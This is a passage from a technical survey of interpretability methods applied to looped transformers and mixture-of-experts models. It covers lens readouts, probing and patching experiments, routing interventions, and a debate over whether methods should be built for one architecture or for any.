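where f is the repeated block of layers. A layer's number now identifies its weights but not the stage. The output after 16 iterations can differ from the output after 32, so a tuned lens trained to predict one may not predict the other. The graph has a cycle until the researcher "unrolls" it into separate uses of each component.

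When a model reuses a component across iterations, switching off the component's weights is a different experiment from switching off one of its uses. Suppose the state starts at 1 and component A adds a copy of the current state at each of three iterations. The state becomes 2, then 4, then 8.

| What the researcher switches off | Final state | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | |
| Any one use of A | 4 | −4 |
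| Any two uses of A | 2 | −6 |
| A's weights, and so all three uses | 1 | −7 |

The single-use effects add up to −12, while removing the weights changes the state by −7. Ablating a single use tests whether A matters at that stage, and removing the weights tests whether the model depends on A at all. A weight edit such as ROME affects every use.

Researchers face a similar choice with sparse autoencoders, which they can train once for all iterations or separately for each. With a shared autoencoder, a researcher can report that the same feature was active at iterations 3 and 9. But if the vectors grow from one iteration to the next, the longest ones dominate the squared error, so the researcher should rescale them first. Separate autoencoders can fit each iteration more closely, but their features don't automatically correspond, and a set trained on 16 iterations has no autoencoder for the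 17th.

Sharing suits transcoders better, because a repeated MLP computes the same function each time and only its inputs change. If the loop also keeps a plain residual sum, the dot product between two transcoder features describes their connection from any iteration to any later one, and a feature can also connect to itself.

### Huginn and the coda lens

Huginn-3.5B has two opening blocks, four repeated blocks (R1 to R4) and two closing blocks (the coda), each a full transformer layer. With 16 iterations, the unrolled network has 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. The loop starts from a random vector, so a patching experiment should use the same vector in both runs. R1 also receives the opening blocks' output at every iteration, so a patch to that output enters the loop 16 times.

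Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether Huginn works through intermediate steps inside the loop. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and instructed it to write only the answer. They decoded each block's output s with the ordinary logit lens and with a coda lens, which runs the closing blocks first:

logits = W_U Norm(C(Norm(s)))

where C stands for the two closing blocks. On 100 problems, the two lenses gave opposite pictures. With the logit lens, the token that the model finally chose ranked high after most blocks but fell sharply after every R4. With the coda lens, it ranked high only after R4. The table gives some of the top tokens from the researchers' examples.

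| Vector decoded | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| Output of R1 | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "answers", "tru" |
| Output of R4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1", "7" |

The architecture explains part of this. During normal use, the coda only receives vectors from R4, so the coda lens at R4 gives the output the model would produce if it stopped after that iteration. At R1, the same lens gives the coda a kind of vector it never normally receives. The logit lens at R4 also departs from normal use, because it skips two blocks that always run before the unembedding. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's output may look different because it has to work as input to both R1 and the coda. Neither point explains why numbers appear in the logit lens after R1, R2 and R3.

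The researchers then looked for reasoning steps in 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. If Huginn reasoned in steps, then for 2 × 3 + 1 the digit 6 should rise in the rankings before 7. They used the logit lens at R3 and the coda lens at R4, where each gave readable tokens. Both digits rose quickly together, with the answer ranked higher. In most problems their order reversed at around iteration 6, which might mean the model re-evaluates its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not pursue this. They concluded that there was little evidence of stepwise reasoning.

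### Missing steps or a poor readout?

Huginn might store the 6 in directions that R1 uses at the next iteration but that have little effect on any output token, and a lens would miss it there. Huginn might also carry out both operations within one iteration, while the lens is applied only once per iteration.

The baseline was also weak. Lu and colleagues compared the two digits with the word "the", but a prompt that calls for a number is likely to raise every digit. An unrelated digit would have been a better control. Since Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 problems correctly, some of the 67 correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, with no reasoning to detect.

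Lu and colleagues' other test doesn't depend on a lens. On GSM8K's word problems, Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve with more. With written steps and 64 iterations, it reached 24.9% under strict marking, so extra iterations are a poor substitute for written reasoning in this model. The test doesn't show how Huginn solves the short problems it gets right, and Lu and colleagues say their results don't rule out hidden reasoning.

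*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must report the node H hops from a starting node. The researchers trained small looped transformers from scratch and scored only the text of the prompts and answers, not the intermediate nodes.

Linear probes showed successive nodes becoming readable in a "staircase" pattern. In a model with a four-layer block and eight iterations, roughly one node became readable per iteration. A model with an eight-layer block and four iterations fitted several hops into each iteration. An ordinary 32-layer transformer could also learn the task at a lower learning rate, but on a four-hop question, no node after the start was readable in the first 25 layers. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all became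 readable between layers 26 and 30.

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the model uses these states by copying in vectors from a second prompt, which had the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three trained models, copying them after the second iteration or later always produced the second prompt's answer. In the third model, this happened only from after the sixth iteration. The iterations that follow the copying therefore continue from the node in the copied state and no longer rely on the starting node in the prompt.

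The logit lens did much worse than the probes. In one model it decoded the right node after each iteration, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at the fourth node to 1.00 at the seventh. But for each number of iterations tested, it tracked every hop in only one of the trained models. A researcher who relied on it would usually have missed a hop-by-hop pattern that probes could find. Probes can miss steps too, since one model reached the right answer even though hops 2 to 7 never became readable.

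Sesodia and colleagues think the weak result on Huginn is partly due to the choice of readout and partly to differences in training. Huginn's training used a random number of iterations at each step and sent gradients through only the last eight, whereas their models always used a fixed number of iterations. Their models have at most about 26 million parameters and no opening or closing blocks, so the staircase shows that looped transformers can compute in steps but doesn't establish that Huginn does.

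### When the answer becomes readable

In a third study, *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) agrees with Lu and colleagues about the lens. Lam-Muir retrained a published 30-million-parameter looped model on 2,000 artificial facts and gave it questions that required following 1 to 10 links. The correct answer typically reached the top of the decoded list after one iteration for one-link questions and after four for ten-link questions. It arrived abruptly, with the gap between the top two tokens typically changing by 5.8 to 8.0 logits in a single iteration. The intermediate entities never became readable through the vocabulary.

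The delay suggests that the model does more computation on longer questions, so the missing entities are poor evidence that it skips the intermediate steps. The experiment measured token ranks and the movement of the state. Neither measurement would identify an entity stored in directions that the unembedding ignores.

After the answer appeared, the state kept moving, but 96% of the squared change lay along the state's existing direction, and the final normalisation removes such changes. Lam-Muir first concluded that the state slows down at the moment of decision, but withdrew the claim when correcting for the state's length reversed the effect.

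Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, explain how a loop can build up length that its readout doesn't register. Write the state as s·u, where s is its size and u its direction. In a pre-norm block the update b depends only on u, so one iteration gives

s·u → s·u + b(u)

The update can keep increasing the size s, but a normalised readout depends only on u, so even a training loss applied after every iteration gives almost no direct signal to control s. In looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters, this training produced final states with average lengths of about 39,000 and 56,000, respectively. Without normalisation in the readout, the average lengths were 44 and 77.

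Large states make a loop look as if it has settled. An update of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns the state by about 5.7 degrees, but the same update turns a state of length 10,000 by only 0.06 degrees. A lens would show almost no change from one iteration to the next, although the block still produces an update of the same size. A steering vector of fixed length would lose its effect in the same way. Sharma and Vu also reset each state to the length it had after the first iteration, and the prediction loss rose by at most 0.0055, so the accumulated length contributed little to the predictions. Their models do not normalise between iterations, and a design that does would avoid the problem.

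These studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Lu and colleagues and Lam-Muir did not find intermediate steps with a lens, and Sesodia and colleagues often did not either. The disagreement is over whether that failure is evidence that the steps are absent. In the hop-following models, the probes and patching show that it isn't. The results conflict more directly on questions about stored facts. Lam-Muir cites a study of another looped model, DiscoLoop, in which the intermediate entity in two-link questions was decodable, and attributes the difference to training. None of these experiments applied probes or patching to Huginn, so it remains unclear whether the intermediate steps are absent in that model.

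### Models that decide when to stop

Some looped models choose their own number of iterations. Ouro, a family of models with up to four, has a small "gate" that computes a probability e_t of stopping after iteration t if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is

q_t = e_t · (1 − e_1) · … · (1 − e_(t−1))

with whatever remains assigned to the last iteration. The model stops when the running total of q_t reaches a threshold.

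A patch can therefore change the depth of the run. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, e_1 is 0.3 and e_2 is 0.5. The running total is 0.3 and then 0.65, so the model stops after two iterations. If a patch lowers e_2 to 0.4, the total reaches only 0.58 and the model runs a third iteration. The measured effect combines the effects of the patched content and the extra iteration. To separate them, a researcher can force both runs to stop at the same iteration. *LT2* (2026) describes a rule in which each token stops separately and its state then stays frozen. At iteration 5, attention may therefore read one token's state from iteration 2 and another's from iteration 5.

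The stopping point may not be a reliable measure of how difficult an input is for the model. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) explains that the values q_t also weight the loss at each iteration during training, so the gate helps shape the states that it later scores. The paper compares this with fixed loss weights on arithmetic problems. A model with fixed weights, stopped once its top answer had a clear lead, reached 95% accuracy after 1.4 iterations on average. The best models with trained gates needed 2.8 or more under the same setting. Fitting a new gate to the frozen states of a jointly trained model did not help, which suggests that the problem was in the states rather than the gate.

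The evidence on Ouro is mixed. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), the model's developers found that the trained gate beat the alternatives at every computing budget on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Popescu and colleagues agree for the 1.4-billion-parameter version, but found that a simple confidence rule did slightly better on the 2.6-billion-parameter version, with 74.7% accuracy against the gate's 74.4% and marginally fewer iterations. Simple rules improved accuracy and reduced computation in three of 12 combinations of model and test. The differences are small and come from single runs, so they do not establish that either approach is better overall.

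### When a patch changes the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can also change which experts run in later layers. Suppose component A has value 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the output is A plus the output of one expert. The router picks expert 1, which computes 3A, when A is above 1.5. Otherwise it picks expert 2, which computes −A.

| A | Expert | Output | Change |
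|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (clean run) | 8 | |
| 1 | 1 (router fixed) | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 (router free to respond) | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 2 (only the expert changed) | 0 | −8 |

Holding the router's choice of experts fixed lets the experiment measure how the original experts respond to the new value. This is the right test for a claim about the circuit that produced the clean answer, but expert 1 now receives an input that the model would have sent elsewhere. If the router is free to choose again, the experiment measures what the model would do. A researcher who fixes the choice of experts must also say whether the weights the router assigns to them can still change.

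Changing only the value gives −4 and changing only the expert gives −8, but changing both gives −8 rather than −12, so there is an interaction of +4. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) divides patching effects into a direct effect, an indirect effect and an interaction, and warns that a patching estimate can include the whole interaction. How much of an effect is due to rerouting therefore depends on how the researcher assigns the interaction.

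Gradients do not capture the jump in output at such a switch, as noted for integrated gradients. In the example, the output changes at a rate of 4 while A is above 1.5 and at a rate of 0 below it. Averaging these rates over the path from 2 to 1 predicts a change of −2, but the actual change is −8. The missing −6 is the jump at 1.5, which sampling more points along the path would not recover.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured this in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, which select 8 of 256 and 8 of 128 experts per layer, respectively. They replaced selected experts in two or three layers at the last token of multiple-choice questions and recorded the change in the logit gap between two answers. They then repeated the runs with the later layers' experts fixed but their weights free to adjust.

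| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect with later experts fixed, relative to free | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Error of a gradient-based prediction, experts free (logits) | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Error of the same prediction, experts fixed (logits) | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Rerouting changed the average size of the effects by less than a tenth but accounted for nearly all the prediction error. An intervention's effect can differ between the two conditions even when the averages are similar. Raising the number of gradient samples from 5 to 20 barely reduced the error, as the example would suggest. Xu and colleagues built a predictor that estimates the later switches, and on Qwen3.6 it found 79% of the five most influential combinations, compared with 63% for the gradient method. But running the interventions directly is currently the better option because it takes less computation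 than the predictor.

### Changing the route alone

A researcher can also change the router's choice of experts instead of editing the activations. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a constant to the router's score for a chosen expert in each of many layers. At a colon that introduced a type in Python code, they promoted the experts the model usually uses for the colon in a clock time. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% when they promoted random experts.

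Promoting experts associated with religion made religious words about seven times as likely as promoting random experts did, but their probability still reached only 0.8%, and the generated text barely changed. The researchers suggest that formats persist because, for example, one digit makes another more likely. Steering just the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

These effects come only partly from the choice of expert. The added constant raised the chosen expert's weight to about 0.96, whereas a top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42. At the normal weight, the religion experts still raised the probability to 3.5 times its usual value, but at a weight of 0.125 the effect disappeared. From the second steered layer onwards, the experts also receive different inputs, because different experts were used in the earlier layers.

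Natural changes in routing seem to matter less than forced ones. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of added context on three models into a routing part and a content part. Inserting the routing part alone changed the models' behaviour, but much of this change depended only on the size of the disturbance. The content part accounted for far more of the context's effect. These results are compatible with the strong effects Athmaram and colleagues found, because their forced routing pushed the router well beyond its usual range.

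Researchers can ablate an expert by setting its matrices to zero or by barring the router from selecting it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) zeroed one selected expert's matrices on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", and the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. The router still selected the zeroed expert, so no other expert replaced it. Barring the expert would let the router select another, which would test whether the model can replace it. Neither ablation has any effect on prompts where the router doesn't select the expert, so an average over all prompts can hide an expert that is essential on a few.

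### Grades for variable depth and variable components

The experiments above cover lenses, probes, patching, ablation and gradients. The other grades follow from the designs.

| Method family | Looped depth | Mixture of experts | What the researcher must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Adapted | Unchanged | Read at the end of an iteration, through any closing blocks |
| Logit lens that skips the closing blocks | Unjustified | Not applicable | |
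| Tuned lens | Adapted | Unchanged | Fix the total number of iterations |
| Jacobian lens | Adapted | Adapted | Fix the number of iterations; allow for missed expert switches |
| Direct logit attribution | Adapted | Unchanged | Give each use of a component its own term |
| Attention maps within a layer | Adapted | Unchanged | Make one map per iteration |
| Ablating a component | Adapted | Adapted | Choose one use or all; say whether another expert fills the gap |
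| Patching, total effect | Adapted | Unchanged | State the iteration and whether the stopping point can change |
| Patching, read as an effect through the original experts | Not applicable | Unjustified with the router free | Fix the router |
| Path patching and circuit discovery | Adapted | Adapted | Unroll the loop; fix the router or include it in the graph |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | Adapted | Unchanged | Share a dictionary across iterations or train one for each |
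| Transcoders | Adapted | Adapted | Train on every iteration; decide how to treat routing |
| Attribution graphs | Adapted | Adapted | Unroll the loop; hold the stopping point and routing fixed |
| Linear probes and causal abstraction | Adapted | Unchanged | Specify the iteration |
| Steering vectors | Adapted | Unchanged | Choose the iterations and allow for the state's length |
| Integrated gradients | Adapted | Adapted | Fix the stopping point and the selected experts |
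| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Adapted | Adapted | Unroll the loop; add a rule for router weights |
| Training-data attribution | Adapted | Unchanged | Combine the gradients from all uses of a weight |
| Parameter decomposition | Adapted | Adapted | Estimate importance at each iteration; allow for expert switches |

Steering needs no change in mixture-of-experts models because researchers usually claim only that the model responds to the added direction. However, part of that response may come from the router selecting different experts. Athmaram and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by removing the part of the steering vector that affects the router's scores. If the router's matrix W maps the remaining vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh for any hidden state h, and the scores at that layer stay the same apart from any rescaling by normalisation. Later layers can transform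 v into something that affects their own routers, so a researcher who wants to rule out rerouting should still compare the experts selected with and without steering.

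## Should methods be built for one architecture or for any?

Most of the grades so far are "unchanged" or "adapted", so researchers can usually keep a method when the architecture changes, though often with extra work. They disagree about how much that work matters. Some would finish explaining one transformer and rebuild the tools later, while others want methods that run on any network from the start. A few avoid the choice by designing networks that suit the methods.

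### Is the first model the hard one?

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, thinks dependence on architecture is a minor concern. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, he calls methods that work on any architecture a "nice-to-have". He argues that nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks English, and nobody knows how GPT-2 does it. He expects explaining the first such model to be much harder than explaining the second, just as understanding one alien mind would make the next easier to understand. He limits the claim to language models because image models seem to him much less capable.

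The argument depends on two premises: that a second model has learned similar algorithms, and that researchers can recognise them even though the model is built from different parts. The evidence is mixed. Zeng and colleagues moved query-setting layers from Qwen3.5 into Granite and restored retrieval, which supports the first premise for simple lookups. But on the hop-following task, a looped transformer worked out about one node per iteration, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer showed no intermediate node in its first 25 layers. A researcher who used an explanation of one of these networks to study the other would have looked for the steps in the wrong places.

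A fair test would give two teams the same task in a new architecture and show only one of them the known transformer circuit. If the team that saw the circuit finished much sooner, StefanHex would be right. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had the GPT-2 circuit to guide them when they studied indirect object identification in Mamba, but no second team did the same work without it, so we can't tell how much time it saved them.

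The LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* asks whether any other model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would be easier to understand. If most of the difficulty comes from language itself, changing the architecture will not remove it, and a researcher may as well keep working with transformers.

StefanHex also expects that fundamental methods, such as sparse autoencoders, will not suddenly break as models grow. These methods take no human concepts as input and rely on mathematical structure in the model. If that structure held from GPT-2 to GPT-5, he thinks it would probably hold in the next model too, although he accepts that it might fail someday. This reasoning is weaker for architecture than for scale, because a developer can remove a mathematical property between one release and the next, as DeepSeek did with the plain residual sum in V4.

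### Do different networks learn the same things?

Researchers often compare two networks by what Ilia Sucholutsky, speaking to Quanta Magazine (2026), called "the similarity of similarities". They give both networks the same inputs, measure how similar each network's vectors are to one another, and compare the two sets of results. Suppose one network represents "cat", "dog" and "jellyfish" as (1,0), (0.8,0.6) and (0,1), and another represents them as (0,1), (−0.6,0.8) and (−1,0). In both, the cosine similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and jellyfish, and 0 for cat and jellyfish. The similarities match exactly, but a steering vector copied from one network to the other would point in the wrong direction. The comparison also doesn't account for how each network computed its vectors.

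Bau Lab at Northeastern University describes several reasons why larger models might converge. Training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions that work for all of them, and bigger networks may be more likely to find a shared solution. Deep networks may also be biased toward simple fits to the data, and more so as they grow. The group also describes "Rosetta neurons", which Dravid and colleagues define as neurons in different models whose activations correlate positively over many inputs. These neurons respond to the same things, but the networks may compute their activations in unrelated ways.

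If these hypotheses are right, architecture should matter less as models grow. Interventions would support StefanHex's case better than correlations do. One such test is whether changing an intermediate result in one model has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the other. The transplant from Qwen3.5 to Granite is close to this test, but it covers only one simple task.

### Is a general method more likely to be right?

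Some commenters who replied to StefanHex valued general methods for a different reason: a method that works while hardly referring to the architecture is more likely to have found the learned algorithm than a quirk of one implementation. They called this weak evidence, and StefanHex concedes that generality may be a sign of a principled method.

Finding the same algorithm in two architectures is weak evidence that a method detects algorithms if the architectures share parts. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of reporting the same algorithm in two networks if it detects algorithms, and a 40% chance if it responds to some part that both networks share. Agreement then only doubles the odds that the method detects algorithms. The more the networks have in common, the higher the second probability and the weaker the evidence. Mamba and GPT-2 both have a pre-norm residual stream, so trying a lens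 on both is not a demanding test.

A linear probe runs on almost any network but can detect information that the network never uses, so a general method doesn't necessarily show how a network computes its output. A method built for one architecture can still make accurate predictions. Elhage and colleagues explained induction heads with an analysis of queries, keys and values that makes sense only for attention, and their account correctly predicted what the heads did on random tokens.

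The better test is to train different architectures on a problem with known intermediate steps, then intervene on each network to check whether the method has found the steps that network uses. Since two networks may solve the problem differently, a good method should sometimes find different algorithms in them.

### Which part of a method is general?

A method built for one architecture can contain a principle that applies to others. One forum commenter considered ROME, a fact-editing method, specific to transformers, but not the general techniques of causal tracing and rank-one editing. ROME proved more widely applicable than that, as Sharma and colleagues later used it on Mamba. Causal tracing needed more changes in diffusion models, where researchers also had to choose a denoising step. A method's name and the architecture it was first used on are therefore poor guides to what it requires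 of a model.

The field's history suggests that principles transfer between architectures more easily than formulas do. Barez and colleagues recall that circuit analysis began with InceptionV1, a convolutional image network, before researchers applied it to language models. The version developed for transformers can't be applied directly to image networks, which have convolution and pooling layers instead of attention and MLPs. Barez and colleagues also see a resemblance between modern circuit discovery and work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states, from recurrent networks.

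Barez and colleagues find in their survey that researchers developed and tested current methods mostly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. The main research programmes have aims that are largely independent of architecture, but their best-known methods depend on it. Researchers have adapted steering, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to recurrent and vision-language models, with varying success. The survey leaves open which findings reflect general principles of neural computation. Published adaptations may also overstate how well methods transfer, since researchers are less likely to write up failed attempts. A record of those failures, and of how much work each successful adaptation took, would be better evidence of transferability than another success on a model with a familiar residual stream.

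People also disagree about the term "model-agnostic". Some reserve it for black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a method can look inside a network and still apply to many architectures. Another replied that anyone who looks inside must assume something specific is there.

Both approaches are right, but the architectural assumptions can be very mild. Integrated gradients require a differentiable network, and causal abstraction requires activations that a researcher can replace. Black-box methods assume less but cannot distinguish two computations that always give the same output. Suppose one network adds a, b and c by computing a + b first, and another computes b + c first. Their outputs match on every input, but replacing the activation that holds the first sum will reveal the difference.

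At the opposite extreme, a method that assumes nothing about a network's structure is likely to reveal little about its mechanism. Any network can in principle be described as a Turing machine, an abstract model of all computation, but very little that is useful can be said about Turing machines in general.

### What if the most important systems are not transformers?

Others who replied to StefanHex worried that language models may not lead to the most capable future systems. Interpretability methods that work only on transformers would then explain weaker systems but not the ones people most need to understand.

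Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how much of a new paradigm such systems would need. It arranges past discoveries as an evolutionary tree, including neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The essay uses the tree to argue about when advanced AI might arrive, but the tree also helps estimate what interpretability could lose to a new paradigm.

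A successor that kept the transformer and changed only its training would still meet every method's formal requirements. One that dropped the transformer but kept deep learning would still have vectors, gradients and weight matrices, so probes and sparse autoencoders would remain available, though attention maps might not. Only a system that wasn't a neural network would rule out all of these methods. The open models of 2026 are close to the first case, with familiar attention and MLP blocks but different connections between them. If later models differ more fundamentally from the transformer, the case for general methods will become stronger.

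One person replying to StefanHex took the opposite view, that a single interpretable model at each level of capability may be enough if there is a good enough case for using it instead of the others. Researchers could then choose the architecture themselves.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do a given task. Averaged across tasks, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's few nodes from the full network severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

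This result is also evidence on the question in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. If two models predict text about equally well and one has much smaller circuits, some of the difficulty of understanding the other comes from how it stores its computations. But the tasks were simple, and the result may not hold for the abilities that make large models hard to explain.

Comparing sparse and dense models at equal loss also leaves out the larger network or extra training that the sparse model will normally need to reach that loss. A network that must keep most of its weights at zero cannot fit its training text better than a network of the same shape that can use all of them.

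*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It tested a weight-sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia-70m as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had their own explanation, which was not true of the dense models. Including the zero weights inflates the share explained, because a zero weight is trivial to explain. If 99% of a network's weights are zero and researchers can explain half of the rest, they can claim to have explained 99.5% of the network.

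The researchers use sparse models partly to develop methods that others could later apply to dense models, once the field has found interpretable units for the dense models' weights. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such units. Methods developed on sparse models would still need to be tested on dense ones, where one weight can be part of many circuits.

Another way to reach dense models is through "bridges", which are linear maps between the vectors of a dense model and those of a sparse one. Researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation can start in one network, continue in the other and still predict text well. This shows that the two networks can exchange useful information between layers, but not that matching layers compute their outputs in the same way.

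Barez and colleagues raise this problem for every interpretable substitute. The original model may contain a deception circuit even if researchers find none in the substitute. Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions, the tests used in causal abstraction, both to check a substitute and to train it to match the original's internal computation.

### The price of separate streams

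Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into two parts:

x = x_t + x_e

Attention updates only the token stream x_t, and the MLPs update only the context stream x_e. Queries, keys and MLP inputs come from the sum of the two streams, but attention values come only from the token stream. In one version the token stream is frozen, so it always holds the original token embeddings, and all updates go into the context stream.

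The frozen version makes attention maps easier to read, because earlier layers no longer mix other tokens into what a head copies. At every layer, what a head copies from position 2 comes only from the second token. The map still doesn't show why the head attended there, because the queries and keys include the context stream.

The design can also limit communication between attention heads. An ordinary "dense" matrix lets every coordinate affect every other. "Independent" mixing keeps each head's coordinates separate. "Kronecker" mixing gives each pair of heads a single number, which scales everything one passes to the other. For six heads and a width of 516, a dense matrix has 266,256 weights, an independent one has 44,376, and a Kronecker one has only 36, so a person can read them all in a table.

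| Mixing | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dense throughout | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker in attention, dense in MLPs | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent in attention, dense in MLPs | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent throughout | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These percentages understate the full increase in loss, because the dense baseline already had split streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the streams raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or to 2.66 with the token stream frozen. Together, the two experiments suggest that the recommended design, with a frozen token stream and Kronecker mixing, has a loss about 6% higher than that of an ordinary single stream. This is a rough estimate, since the experiments used different vocabularies and lengths of training. The percentage increase in perplexity is larger, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For example, an increase in loss from 2.42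 to 2.62 raises perplexity by about 22%.

The benefits are less certain than the costs. In the model with independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the correct antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25–30% for heads in the dense model. This suggests more specialised heads, but it measures only where they attend. Kerce and Fox also removed each stream in turn. Loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream, which they take to confirm that the streams have separate functions. But the token stream carries the input words, so removing it would greatly increase loss however the rest of the computation was divided.

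In another test, they multiplied the attention scores by 16 before the softmax, which makes each head put nearly all its weight on one token. Loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing and 27% with independent attention. They infer from this robustness that the models learned discrete algorithms. But the dense model's loss rose by only 20%, so the robustness doesn't depend on restricting communication between heads.

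All these models had fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on school materials for young children. Kerce and Fox warn that the drawbacks may grow with model size and more varied text. StefanHex suspects that very small story-writing models rely mostly on statistics about pairs and triples of words, so fully explaining one might teach researchers little about advanced language. The case for interpretable designs would be much stronger if a model with billions of parameters kept its small circuits or specialised heads with similar drawbacks.

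Developers who compete on performance may reject an architecture that performs even slightly worse. Xie and colleagues reported that mHC lowered the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model by 0.021, and DeepSeek adopted it although it complicates the residual stream. Kronecker mixing alone raised the loss by 0.06. The two figures come from very different models and texts, but they suggest that developers may choose an architecture for a very small improvement. Barez and colleagues expect methods that explain already trained networks to remain important in the medium term, because deployed systems still use conventional dense designs.
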